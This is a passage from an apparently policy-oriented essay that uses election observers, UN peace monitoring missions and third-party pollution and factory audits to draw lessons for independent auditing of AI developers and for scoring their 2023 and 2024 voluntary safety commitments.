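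Friendly observers can be useful to a government even if few people believe them. Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023), in *Competing Verdicts*, found that conflicting judgements make people less certain whether misconduct took place and whether observers are reliable. A friendly group therefore weakens honest groups merely by disagreeing with them. The shared declaration of 2005 was meant to set a professional standard, but low-quality groups have continued to multiply.

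In AI, the equivalent would be a developer that chooses a lenient auditor, or hires a second one to contradict the first.

Inviting more observers to weaken a critical verdict can backfire. In Peru in 2000, the government invited additional observers, who agreed with the others that there had been fraud. Their agreement made the reports more credible and increased the pressure on the president. Inviting many observers may therefore not weaken the verdict if the government cannot predict what all of them will conclude.

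### When a powerful government rejects the verdict

Researchers can randomly assign observers to polling stations, but not damning verdicts to countries. The experiments therefore measure conduct at particular places over days or weeks. They cannot show whether a government that has stolen an election will give up power when observers report the theft.

Other evidence suggests that this depends largely on who acts on the report. Condemnation by international observers helped set off large protests in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. In Kazakhstan, by contrast, the government invited a mix of observer groups, some of which criticised the election. The official result stood, and no mass protests followed. Kocharian also stayed in office after the OSCE's critical report on Armenia.

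Governments have become skilled at resisting observers' critical reports. According to *Blaming the Refs*, a draft study of how governments respond, they attack the observers' credibility, question their motives and quote more favourable assessments from friendly groups. Observers have some protection against this when their reports influence foreign aid, because a donor can cut aid whether or not the government accepts the criticism. A government that needs no aid and faces no protests can wait for the observers to leave.

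## Case histories of monitoring missions that held and failed

Mission histories show what governments and armed groups did after monitors reported violations. The six missions in the table differ in how firmly the parties consented, what the monitors could do, and how much outsiders cared about the results.

| Mission | Agreement | Approximate size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador (ONUSAL), 1991–1995 | Chapultepec accords, 1992 | 370 military observers and 300 police, plus civilians | Peace held |
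| Cambodia (UNTAC), 1992–1993 | Paris agreements, 1991 | 22,000 people, mostly soldiers | The election succeeded, disarmament failed |
| Angola (UNAVEM II), 1991–1995 | Bicesse accords, 1991 | 350 military observers and 126 police, plus 400 election observers | War resumed within weeks of the election |
| Ukraine (OSCE), 2014–2022 | Minsk agreements, 2014 and 2015 | Several hundred unarmed civilians | Russia launched a full-scale invasion |
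| Mali (MINUSMA), 2013–2023 | Algiers agreement, 2015 | Up to 15,000 soldiers and police | The host expelled the mission |
| Colombia (UN Verification Mission), since 2017 | Final Peace Agreement, 2016 | At first 120 unarmed observers, plus civilians | The rebels disarmed, but most commitments remain unfinished |

### El Salvador: exhausted parties and outside pressure

El Salvador's civil war killed about 75,000 people in 12 years and ended in a draw. As Doyle recounts, the army stopped the FMLN rebels in the capital, San Salvador, but the army's offensive got no farther than the foothills of the mountains where the rebels were based. Political scientists call a draw like this a "hurting stalemate" when both sides know they can't win and suffer from continuing to fight. The stalemate in El Salvador began to hurt both sides when Cuba and Nicaragua announced that they would stop supporting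 the FMLN and the United States announced that it would stop supporting the government.

Under the accords of January 1992, the FMLN had to disarm and become a political party. The government had to shrink the army, remove abusive officers, create a new police force and transfer land to former fighters. ONUSAL, the UN observer mission, had already arrived before the ceasefire to monitor a human rights agreement that let its staff visit any place without notice and interview anyone in private. It could not compel anyone to do anything. The government, the FMLN and the parties in the legislature supervised the accords through a joint commission called COPAZ, which ONUSAL attended as an observer.

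The timetable tied each side's steps to the other's. The FMLN was to demobilise in five groups while the government carried out its reforms. When the government fell behind on land reforms, the FMLN held back its next group. The UN negotiated new dates, and the last group demobilised in December 1992.

Two serious violations followed. A panel of three Salvadoran civilians had named about 100 officers for dismissal or transfer, but President Alfredo Cristiani kept 15 of them in service. In January 1993 the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that this broke the accords. The United States held back $11 million in military aid, and the last of the officers were gone by mid-1993.

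In May 1993, a secret FMLN arms store blew up in Managua, Nicaragua. ONUSAL had verified the weapons the FMLN declared, but the rebels had hidden roughly 30% of their arsenal in more than 100 places across three countries. The Secretary-General called this the most serious violation so far but urged Cristiani not to ban the FMLN as a party. The FMLN revealed its other stores, and by August they were empty. The monitors had missed a breach that could have restarted the war, and it came to light by accident. Peace probably survived because neither side wanted to fight again.

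Outside pressure on both sides was unusually well organised. Venezuela, Mexico, Spain and Colombia acted as "friends of the Secretary-General", and the United States often joined them. Doyle credits such groups with giving the UN influence and money that it lacks, and with keeping interested governments from working against each other. Each friend can also reassure a different faction. In Cambodia, for example, China reassured the Khmer Rouge and France reassured Prince Sihanouk. But a friend may use the UN's good name for its own national ends, so Doyle recommends that a UN official chair the meetings.

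### Cambodia: the obsolescing bargain

UNTAC, the UN's transitional authority in Cambodia, was far more powerful than ONUSAL. It had thousands of soldiers and the right to supervise ministries, and it ran the election itself. But in June 1992 the Khmer Rouge refused to send its troops to the UN's camps, and disarmament collapsed.

UNTAC's leverage shrank as the UN invested more in it, a pattern Doyle calls an "obsolescing bargain". UNTAC was also slow to arrive, which wasted the months when it had the most leverage. Doyle writes that it lost much of its authority in early 1992 as the factions and the public grew disappointed. He concedes that the Khmer Rouge had some grounds to complain that the UN was not ready to receive Khmer Rouge troops.

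The UN had hoped to keep some leverage by using reconstruction aid to reward cooperation. In June 1992 a senior American official, Lawrence Eagleburger, proposed giving aid only to the factions that complied. But the Khmer Rouge could live off illicit trade across the Thai border, apparently with help from parts of the Thai military. The suspicions of rival factions also blocked much of the reconstruction in the 80% of Cambodia that the Phnom Penh government controlled.

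Doyle persuasively explains why some parts of the mission succeeded anyway. Disarming the factions and supervising ministries required steady cooperation from every faction, and each one stopped cooperating at some point because it thought the process was turning against it. The election and the return of refugees required much less from the factions, because UNTAC had its own staff and authority for both. UNTAC could also reach voters directly through its radio station. Only active military opposition could have stopped the vote, and about 90% of registered voters took part.

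Force still mattered in protecting the election. UNTAC appealed to all the factions to protect it, and the government's army responded by pushing the Khmer Rouge away from the towns, so an impartial appeal helped one armed party against another. Doyle saw this in Stoung, a small town surrounded by the Khmer Rouge, where Indonesian peacekeepers formed an inner ring while government soldiers held an outer one and brought in voters by truck.

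The Khmer Rouge fought on as an insurgency until the late 1990s. The party that had governed before the election lost the vote but forced its way into a coalition, and its leader, Hun Sen, ousted his partner in 1997. Doyle had observed that voters have power only for the few minutes it takes to vote, unless courts and an impartial police force can enforce the result.

An auditor's position could weaken in the same way as UNTAC's. A developer may value its association with the auditor most before the first review. Later, the auditor has committed staff and its reputation to the arrangement and relies on the income, and the developer can make access difficult. Automatic copies of test records would be harder for the developer to obstruct than interviews it has to schedule.

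### Angola: an accurate verdict without backing

In May 1991 Angola's government and the UNITA rebels agreed to merge their armies and hold an election. The two sides were to monitor each other through joint teams, and UNAVEM II, the UN's small verification mission, mostly checked that the teams were working. Its head, Margaret Anstee, compared running the mission with so few resources to flying a jumbo jet with only enough fuel for a small propeller plane.

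The election went ahead in September 1992 although fewer than half of the soldiers due to demobilise had done so. President José Eduardo dos Santos won 49.6% and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, 40%, which meant a second round. Savimbi alleged fraud. The UN investigated, and Anstee declared the election "generally free and fair". By the end of October the country was back at war, and about 300,000 people may have died in the next two years. The Security Council did not impose an arms and fuel embargo on UNITA until September 1993.

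The UN's verdict on Angola's election was probably right, but it did not restrain the loser, who still had an army. Angola also had a stalemate, but as Doyle points out, both sides profited from it. UNITA sold diamonds and the government sold oil. The presidency was worth fighting for, and the timetable did not require disarmament before the election.

UNAVEM II was too small, but its size can't fully explain its failure. After a new agreement in 1994, the UN sent about 7,000 peacekeepers, but war still resumed in 1998 and ended only after the army killed Savimbi in 2002. The mission in Mozambique went better. The UN delayed the election until the armies had demobilised, and its envoy, Aldo Ajello, used a fund financed by Italy to help the rebels become a political party. Those rebels had no diamonds to fund them, which must have made his offer more attractive.

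Doyle uses Rwanda as his example of a light mission in a hard case. In January 1994 the commander of about 2,500 peacekeepers there warned of hidden weapons and plans for mass killing. UN headquarters forbade him to seize the weapons, and the Security Council cut the force to 270 after the genocide began.

### Ukraine: detailed reports with little consequence

The OSCE sent unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine in March 2014, after all 57 member states, including Russia, agreed. Their main task soon became monitoring the ceasefire under the Minsk agreements between Ukraine and the Russian-backed forces in the east. They used patrols, fixed cameras and drones, and published a report almost every day.

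Few missions have documented violations so thoroughly. The monitors recorded more than 400,000 in 2017 and almost 300,000 in 2019. A single shot or explosion could count as a violation. The monitors reported times, places and types of weapon, but as a rule did not identify who had broken the ceasefire. This made the mission neutral in the strict sense. A careful reader could often work out who was responsible, but each side could still cite the totals against the other.

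The monitors also could not see everything. Armed groups often turned patrols back, mostly in areas outside the government's control, and the mission had little access to the stretch of border through which Russia could supply those groups.

In 2015 the European Union tied its economic sanctions on Russia to full implementation of the Minsk agreements. It renewed the sanctions every six months whether the monitors' count of violations had risen or fallen, so Russia, which denied being a party to the conflict, had little to gain from a month with fewer violations.

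The mission was useful in smaller ways, such as arranging local truces so that workers could repair water pipes and power lines. After the sides agreed on stricter ceasefire measures in July 2020, recorded violations fell sharply. The UN counted about 2,000 civilian deaths in the conflict in 2014 and about 25 in 2021. Most of that decline came from the front line stabilizing in 2015, so the monitors can take credit for only part of it. This fits Fortna's view that peacekeepers help control accidents and local clashes but cannot stop a party determined to attack.

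Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The mission evacuated its international staff, and Russia then blocked the renewal of its mandate, which expired on 31 March. Russian-backed authorities detained several of its Ukrainian employees and sentenced two of them to 13 years in prison. A monitor that depends on consent can lose access when its reports matter most, and its staff may be unable to leave.

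### Mali: a host withdraws consent

Unlike the OSCE, the UN mission in Mali (MINUSMA) could have up to about 15,000 soldiers and police, and its Chapter VII mandate let it use force to protect civilians. From 2015 it also supported an agreement between the government and armed groups in the north. The Carter Center, the agreement's independent observer, reported that the parties had carried out 22% of its provisions by 2017 and 23% by 2020.

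After coups in Mali in 2020 and 2021, the new military government hired fighters from the Russian Wagner group and restricted the UN mission's flights. In May 2023 the UN's human rights office reported that Malian troops and foreign fighters had killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura the year before. The government had kept investigators out of Moura, so they relied on interviews and satellite images. The government rejected the report and accused the investigators of espionage.

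In June, Mali's foreign minister told the Security Council that the mission must leave without delay. The Council ended the mandate two weeks later, and the peacekeepers were gone by the end of the year. Fighting between the army and the northern groups had resumed before they left, and in January 2024 the government declared the agreement over.

The Moura report was one of several reasons for the expulsion. The government also complained, with some justice, that the mission had failed to make the country safer, and it now had another source of military help. But the timing shows the risk an impartial monitor takes when it accuses its host. Under Chapter VII, the Council could in theory have kept the mission in Mali, but few countries would have left their soldiers there against the government's will.

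### Colombia: hundreds of commitments, tracked one by one

Colombia's 2016 agreement with the FARC rebels offers the closest parallel to an audit of published promises. The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame has tracked 578 commitments since the signing (University of Notre Dame, *Launch of the Kroc Institute’s Tenth Report on Colombian Peace Accord Implementation*, 2026). The agreement gives Kroc this role. A UN mission separately verifies parts of the agreement on the ground, and the Secretary-General reports to the Security Council every 90 days.

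The rebels quickly kept their central promise. More than 13,600 fighters handed over their weapons, and in 2017 Colombia had its lowest murder rate in over three decades, according to MercoPress' *Colombia's peace deal turns ten with 36% of its commitments fulfilled* (2026).

Progress on the rest has been slow. Kroc rated 25% of the commitments as complete in late 2019 and 32% in late 2023. MercoPress reported a figure of 36% for the tenth anniversary in November 2026, which probably comes from Kroc's latest annual report. That report covers the ninth year, and the Peace Accords Matrix's *Colombia Barometer Initiative Reports* page dates it to May. At the average pace since 2019, completing the remaining commitments would take about 35 more years, but the agreement allows five.

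The parties to the Colombian peace agreement have been better at starting work on their commitments than at finishing it. The share of commitments on which no work had begun fell from 24% in 2019 to 10% in 2023. But another 39% were still only minimally implemented in 2023, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Kroc Institute releases eighth report on Colombian peace agreement implementation*.

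In its report of June 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave figures for several of the larger promises:

| Promise | Target | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Land for poor farmers and victims | 3 million hectares | Almost 370,000 hectares delivered (12%), of which 114,000 with full title |
| Legal recognition of land that people already hold | 7 million hectares | About 4.1 million hectares (58%) |
| Rural poverty | Halve it within 15 years | Down from 38.6% in 2018 to 22.4% in 2025 |

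The poverty figure shows that an agreement's goals can advance, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the agreement, while its specific promises lag. The land figures depend heavily on what counts as handing over land. At the average pace since 2016, the state would need about 70 more years to hand over the remaining land, or about 240 if only land with full title counts. MercoPress cites an estimate of 400 years from Colombia's Comptroller's Office, which may use an even stricter definition.

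UN staff also follow individual cases, where they can find problems that would not show up in a national percentage. In one case, 19 women who were victims of the war received land that had once belonged to a paramilitary leader, but the UN reported that they were still waiting for the equipment to start a poultry farm.

The gravest failure is in protecting former fighters. By June 2026 the UN had counted 493 killings of former combatants since the agreement was signed, including five in 2026. By September, that year's count had reached 13, according to MercoPress. Colombian investigators had obtained 109 convictions for attacks on former fighters by June, but only five of the people convicted were main instigators. Much of the violence comes from armed groups that now fight over territory the FARC left. These groups never signed the agreement or rejected it, so a monitor of the agreement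 has little influence over them.

The Security Council discusses this information every three months but attaches no penalty to slow progress. Colombia's Constitutional Court has more direct power. The UN credits the government with strengthening its system for responding to early warnings of violence, in line with the court's rulings.

The FARC lost most of its leverage when it disarmed. In El Salvador, the rebels could hold back a group of fighters when the government fell behind on its promises of land. In Colombia, the rebels gave up their weapons within months, while the state's promises run for 15 years. Walter's argument about disarmed parties applies here in a milder form. The former rebels cannot make the state keep its promises, but they have not faced annihilation as a group.

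Colombia's case also shows that the Security Council can shrink a monitor's mandate without ending the mission. In October 2025 the Council removed transitional justice and the peace agreement's chapter on Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities from the mission's tasks, although Colombia wanted to keep them. The United States welcomed the smaller mandate, saying that such missions try to do too much and cost too much. Russia's representative blamed an American veto threat and a quarrel between Washington and Colombia, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2798 (2025) by Recorded Vote of 13 in Favour* (2025). Colombia's government and the former rebels then agreed to ask the UN human rights office and the Organization of American States to help verify the parts the Council had dropped.

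A year later, the host government itself wanted less monitoring. President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August 2026 and calls the agreement a "mess", asked the Council to end the verification of rural reform. The Council agreed on 30 October, and the mission now covers only the reintegration of former fighters and security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *Security Council renews mandate of UN Verification Mission in Colombia* (2026). Xinhua's *Colombia celebra renovación del mandato de Misión de Verificación ONU* (2026) reports that the government presented the change as recognition that national institutions can manage rural policy themselves.

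That may be its sincere view, but rural reform was also among the least implemented parts of the agreement in Kroc's 2023 data. The government is still bound by its promise on land, but the UN mission will no longer report on whether the government keeps it. Kroc's role does not depend on the Council, so one of the two monitors can continue tracking that promise. It would be harder to end scrutiny of AI developers' commitments if more than one auditor had the right to check them, under separate arrangements.

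### Why some agreements held

Among the six missions, neither size nor quality of reporting distinguishes the successes from the failures. El Salvador and Angola had similar numbers of military observers but opposite results, and Mali expelled one of the largest missions. The OSCE produced the most detailed reports, but its mission still failed. In El Salvador, ONUSAL missed almost a third of the FMLN's weapons, yet the peace lasted.

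The parties' own prospects explain more. In El Salvador both sides expected to lose by fighting on, whereas in Angola both could pay for another war. It also mattered whether someone with leverage over the violator used it in time. American aid gave Cristiani a reason to remove the officers within months. But UNITA had been back at war for almost a year before the embargo, the Khmer Rouge had its own income, and the EU's sanctions did not vary with Russia's conduct. In Colombia nobody penalizes the state for delivering land slowly.

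This pattern fits the theory and the statistics on conditional incentives, but six missions chosen for their differences cannot confirm it. With so few cases, several other explanations also fit. For example, the end of the Cold War removed foreign support for the war in El Salvador, and Savimbi may have been unusually unwilling to accept defeat. A hurting stalemate is also easier to recognise afterwards. If Angola had stayed at peace, historians might now describe both sides as exhausted. Nor can anyone know whether El Salvador's two tired armies would have kept the peace without ONUSAL.

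The order of events within a case is firmer evidence. Cristiani kept the officers, the UN reported it, the United States froze the aid, and the officers left. Even there, Washington might have acted without the UN's report. Single cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. Ukraine shows that thorough public reporting is not always enough to hold an agreement, and a host government can force out even a large armed mission, as Mali did.

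## Experiments on auditors paid by the firms they check

The UN's member states pay for its missions, so it did not risk losing a fee when it reported that President Cristiani of El Salvador had kept abusive officers in service. But companies often choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor may therefore lose a client by reporting a breach, and may gain others by being known for leniency. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised trial with industrial plants in India.

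### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly outside audits for plants with high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The auditor sent the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

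*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

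With the regulator's help, the economists ran a two-year trial at 473 plants, starting in 2009. At about half of the plants, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The economists call these repeat visits back-checks.
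- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of those plants, so the economists could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

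| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to the back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors had typically made plants look just clean enough to comply. For particulates such as soot and dust, 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

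Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too were much less likely to report compliance at the plants in the reformed group. So the improvement came at least partly from firms reporting differently when their incentives changed, not just from honest firms joining the new scheme.

The trial cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because the economists introduced them as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, a plant can still shop for a lenient auditor, and without back-checks, a well-paid auditor can take the money and invent the readings. There is some evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own, because reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped relative to the others just when the bonus began. But this is a comparison over time, which the trial did not randomize.

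### Pollution and the regulator's penalties

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The difference is statistically significant, but a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the economists capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

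*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. The original article finds a reduction mainly in water pollution and no significant change in air pollution.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. These plants also risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where they found readings up to one and a half times the limit.

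Plants with moderate pollution also got more accurate reports, but they cleaned up little or not at all. This fits Matanock and Lichtenheld's finding that peace missions work better when benefits depend on compliance. But these plants also had less pollution to cut, so the result can't isolate the effect of reporting without penalties. The trial also did not test the effect of making reports public, because the audit reports went only to the regulator and the plant.

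The trial lasted only two years, and the economists warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude. Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by 3ie, the non-profit that funded the study, attributes this partly to unusual local conditions. A court had ordered the audits, citizens were campaigning against pollution, and even industry and the auditors agreed that the old system was failing.

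### Evidence from factory audits and finance

Clothing and electronics brands also send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for violations such as child labour and blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits, which listed an average of 6.5 violations each. The researchers compared audits of the same factory under different conditions.

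| Condition | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| A member of the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more course | about 2% more |
| The team includes men and women, not only men | 7% more |

This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial's because nobody re-inspected the factories, so a shorter list of violations might mean there were fewer to find. Factories with something to hide are unlikely to have skewed the results by choosing to pay for their own audits, because the brands nearly always decided who would pay.

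The 8% difference is small compared with the extent of false reporting in Gujarat. This may be because the factories usually paid for the audit without controlling it, whereas the Indian plants could also choose their auditor. If so, choosing the auditor matters more than paying for the audit, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

Duflo and colleagues summarise a study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose.

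Financial auditing also provides evidence for a cheap safeguard that still lets the company pay its auditor. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results there, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party checks on AI developers.

### Whether reputation or oversight is enough

Reputation might keep company-paid auditors honest, because reports that nobody believes are worth little to clients. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect among 17 firms that plants in Gujarat had chosen as their auditors. Fifteen of the 17 understated pollution on average, although the understatement was statistically significant for only seven. The worst firm understated it by 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were about right.

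An audit firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12% more than one at the 25th, though this difference could be due to chance. Its clients also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. The economists think cleaner plants hired strict auditors to signal to the regulator that they had little to hide, while dirtier plants hired lenient ones.

If this is right, reputation can keep some company-paid auditors honest but not the whole market, because the plants that most needed a strict auditor were the least likely to hire one. Hiring a strict auditor also worked as a signal only because the regulator knew which auditors were good. In AI, a careful developer might likewise hire a demanding auditor to impress customers or governments, but a careless developer could look for a lenient auditor, the equivalent of a friendly election observer.

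Oversight of the auditors is more promising. In Gujarat, after the colleges back-checked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm's reports became more accurate at plants that still chose and paid it. The economists call this evidence tentative, but it suggests a credible chance of getting caught can help even when the company hires the auditor. Formal powers seem to do much less when nobody uses them. Before the trial, Gujarat's regulator could already decertify dishonest auditors, but false reports were still common.

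In the carbon offset market, developers of projects such as forest protection sell credits for the emissions they claim to prevent. They hire auditors to confirm these claims, and the auditors must be accredited by registries such as Verra, as Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) explains. Coglianese and Giles studied 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits. Of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024, 64% had validated at least one of these projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025).

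The registry Verra objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers picked 95 projects they already knew to be bad, out of 2,485. This is a fair criticism of the 64% figure. If only those 95 were bad and they were spread randomly among auditors, a firm that had validated 25 projects would have a 62% chance of having approved at least one. But the number of bad projects is probably much higher. Giles and Coglianese (2025) write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real emission reductions. Accreditation has evidently not been enough to prevent this.

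None of these studies isolates the effect of legal liability, though an auditor that had to compensate the victims of a false report might well be more careful.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

Researchers proposed borrowing from such audit systems before the current arrangements for frontier AI existed. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. At the time, most policy proposals for AI relied on companies auditing their own systems. Raji and her co-authors identified five features that an audit system has to settle:

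- whom to audit, and on what questions
- how independent the auditor is, including who selects and pays it
- what access and legal protection the auditor gets
- what qualifications and standards apply
- what has to happen after the audit, such as publication

Raji and her co-authors warned that audits were unlikely to make companies accountable without attention to this design. One of their examples is HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools and had a consultancy audit its product. They cite the conflicting accounts of that audit as a sign of what can go wrong when the company controls publication of the audit.

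Their list also helps show how far the Gujarat result applies elsewhere. The trial changed the second feature and strengthened the checks on auditors' work, but the rest was largely in place already. The law specified which plants needed an audit, auditors could enter them, every pollutant had a standard measurement and a legal limit, and the regulator punished the worst offenders. We can therefore learn from the trial what independence adds to a working system of regulation, but much less about what it would achieve without the other parts.

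The 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers all five features. To protect independence, lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company, auditors would avoid depending heavily on one client, and staff would wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. A supervisory body, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. AEF-1 is an early standard for AI evaluations from a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025. It already requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on results.

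Brundage and his co-authors consider this last rule insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring more work. They list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry-wide levy. They do not choose among these because the evidence is limited, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026.

The table sorts the main safeguards by the evidence supporting them. All of that evidence comes from outside AI, so even the trial applies to AI only by analogy.

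| Safeguard | Support |
|---|---|
| Random assignment, fixed central payment and back-checks together | Randomised trial |
| Bonus for accuracy | Timing of a change within the trial |
| Back-checks while the company still chooses and pays | Tentative comparison within the trial |
| Payment by someone other than the company | Observational studies of factory audits and credit ratings |
| Training, and changing the individual auditors | Observational study of factory audits |
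| Lead auditor's signature | Research on financial auditing |
| Waiting periods, limits on income from one client, disclosure of conflicts | Analogy with practice in other industries |
| Payment by insurers | Argument from incentives |

The argument for insurers is that they lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they want accurate audits. I find this only partly convincing, because an insurer cares about the losses it has agreed to cover, and the worst harms from an AI system could far exceed any policy's limit or fall outside its terms.

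A central fund and random assignment have stronger evidence behind them but would be harder to set up for AI than for pollution in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar plants. Brundage and his co-authors estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and many of their organisations specialise in one kind of risk. A random draw might give a developer an auditor without the necessary expertise, so it would make more sense to draw from those qualified for the task.

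An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex cases. But the factory audits suggest that returning auditors report less, so an audit firm could keep the assignment for several years while changing the people it sends.

Back-checks are easier to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of a model. This would expose invented or careless results, but it would not settle whether an auditor was right to judge a risk acceptable, because there is no equivalent of a pollution limit for that judgment.

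Random assignment also works only if a developer has to accept the auditor it gets. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit could officially lose its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the trial did not submit one in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked the penalty.

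## How AI developers have kept their published commitments

People checking whether an AI developer has kept its promises mostly have to rely on what the developer publishes, whereas the back-checkers in Gujarat could measure a plant's pollution themselves. Several groups have used this published material to score developers, and others have accused companies of breaking specific promises.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

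In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to a White House (2023) fact sheet, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies made eight promises, which included letting insiders and outsiders probe their models for dangers (red-teaming), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

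At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and the thresholds at which it would consider them intolerable. These details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so no outsider decides which risks are intolerable.

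### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They asked all 30 about each of the 16 companies, for a total of 480 items. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

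The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest (83%) and Apple the lowest (13%). For the other 47% of items, the team found too little public evidence to award a point. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it acted and did not say so, so the companies did not necessarily break 47% of their promises. Apart from the promise on public reporting, they had never agreed to publish evidence.

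The scores for individual promises also need careful reading. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and audio (92%), but half of the 16 got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage of the article gives 23%, but only 17% fits the company scores it lists.) Public documents are an especially poor guide to how well companies protect weights, because companies have good reason not to describe their security to potential thieves. An auditor with access could check the security and report the result without revealing the details.

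Vague commitments could instead make a company's score too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct contradicted it, because the commitment did not say how much was enough.

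### The Seoul promises and later scorecards

The promise to publish a framework is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether the document exists. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, shows that 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework and six had not. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Two of the six without a framework, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had none in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

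A company can publish a safety framework that promises little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject cannot fully explain the low scores.

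These percentages measure the wording of the frameworks rather than the companies' conduct, but the wording determines what an auditor can check. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what evidence would meet the description, so an auditor would struggle to find a breach. The scorers work for the non-profit SaferAI, which helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

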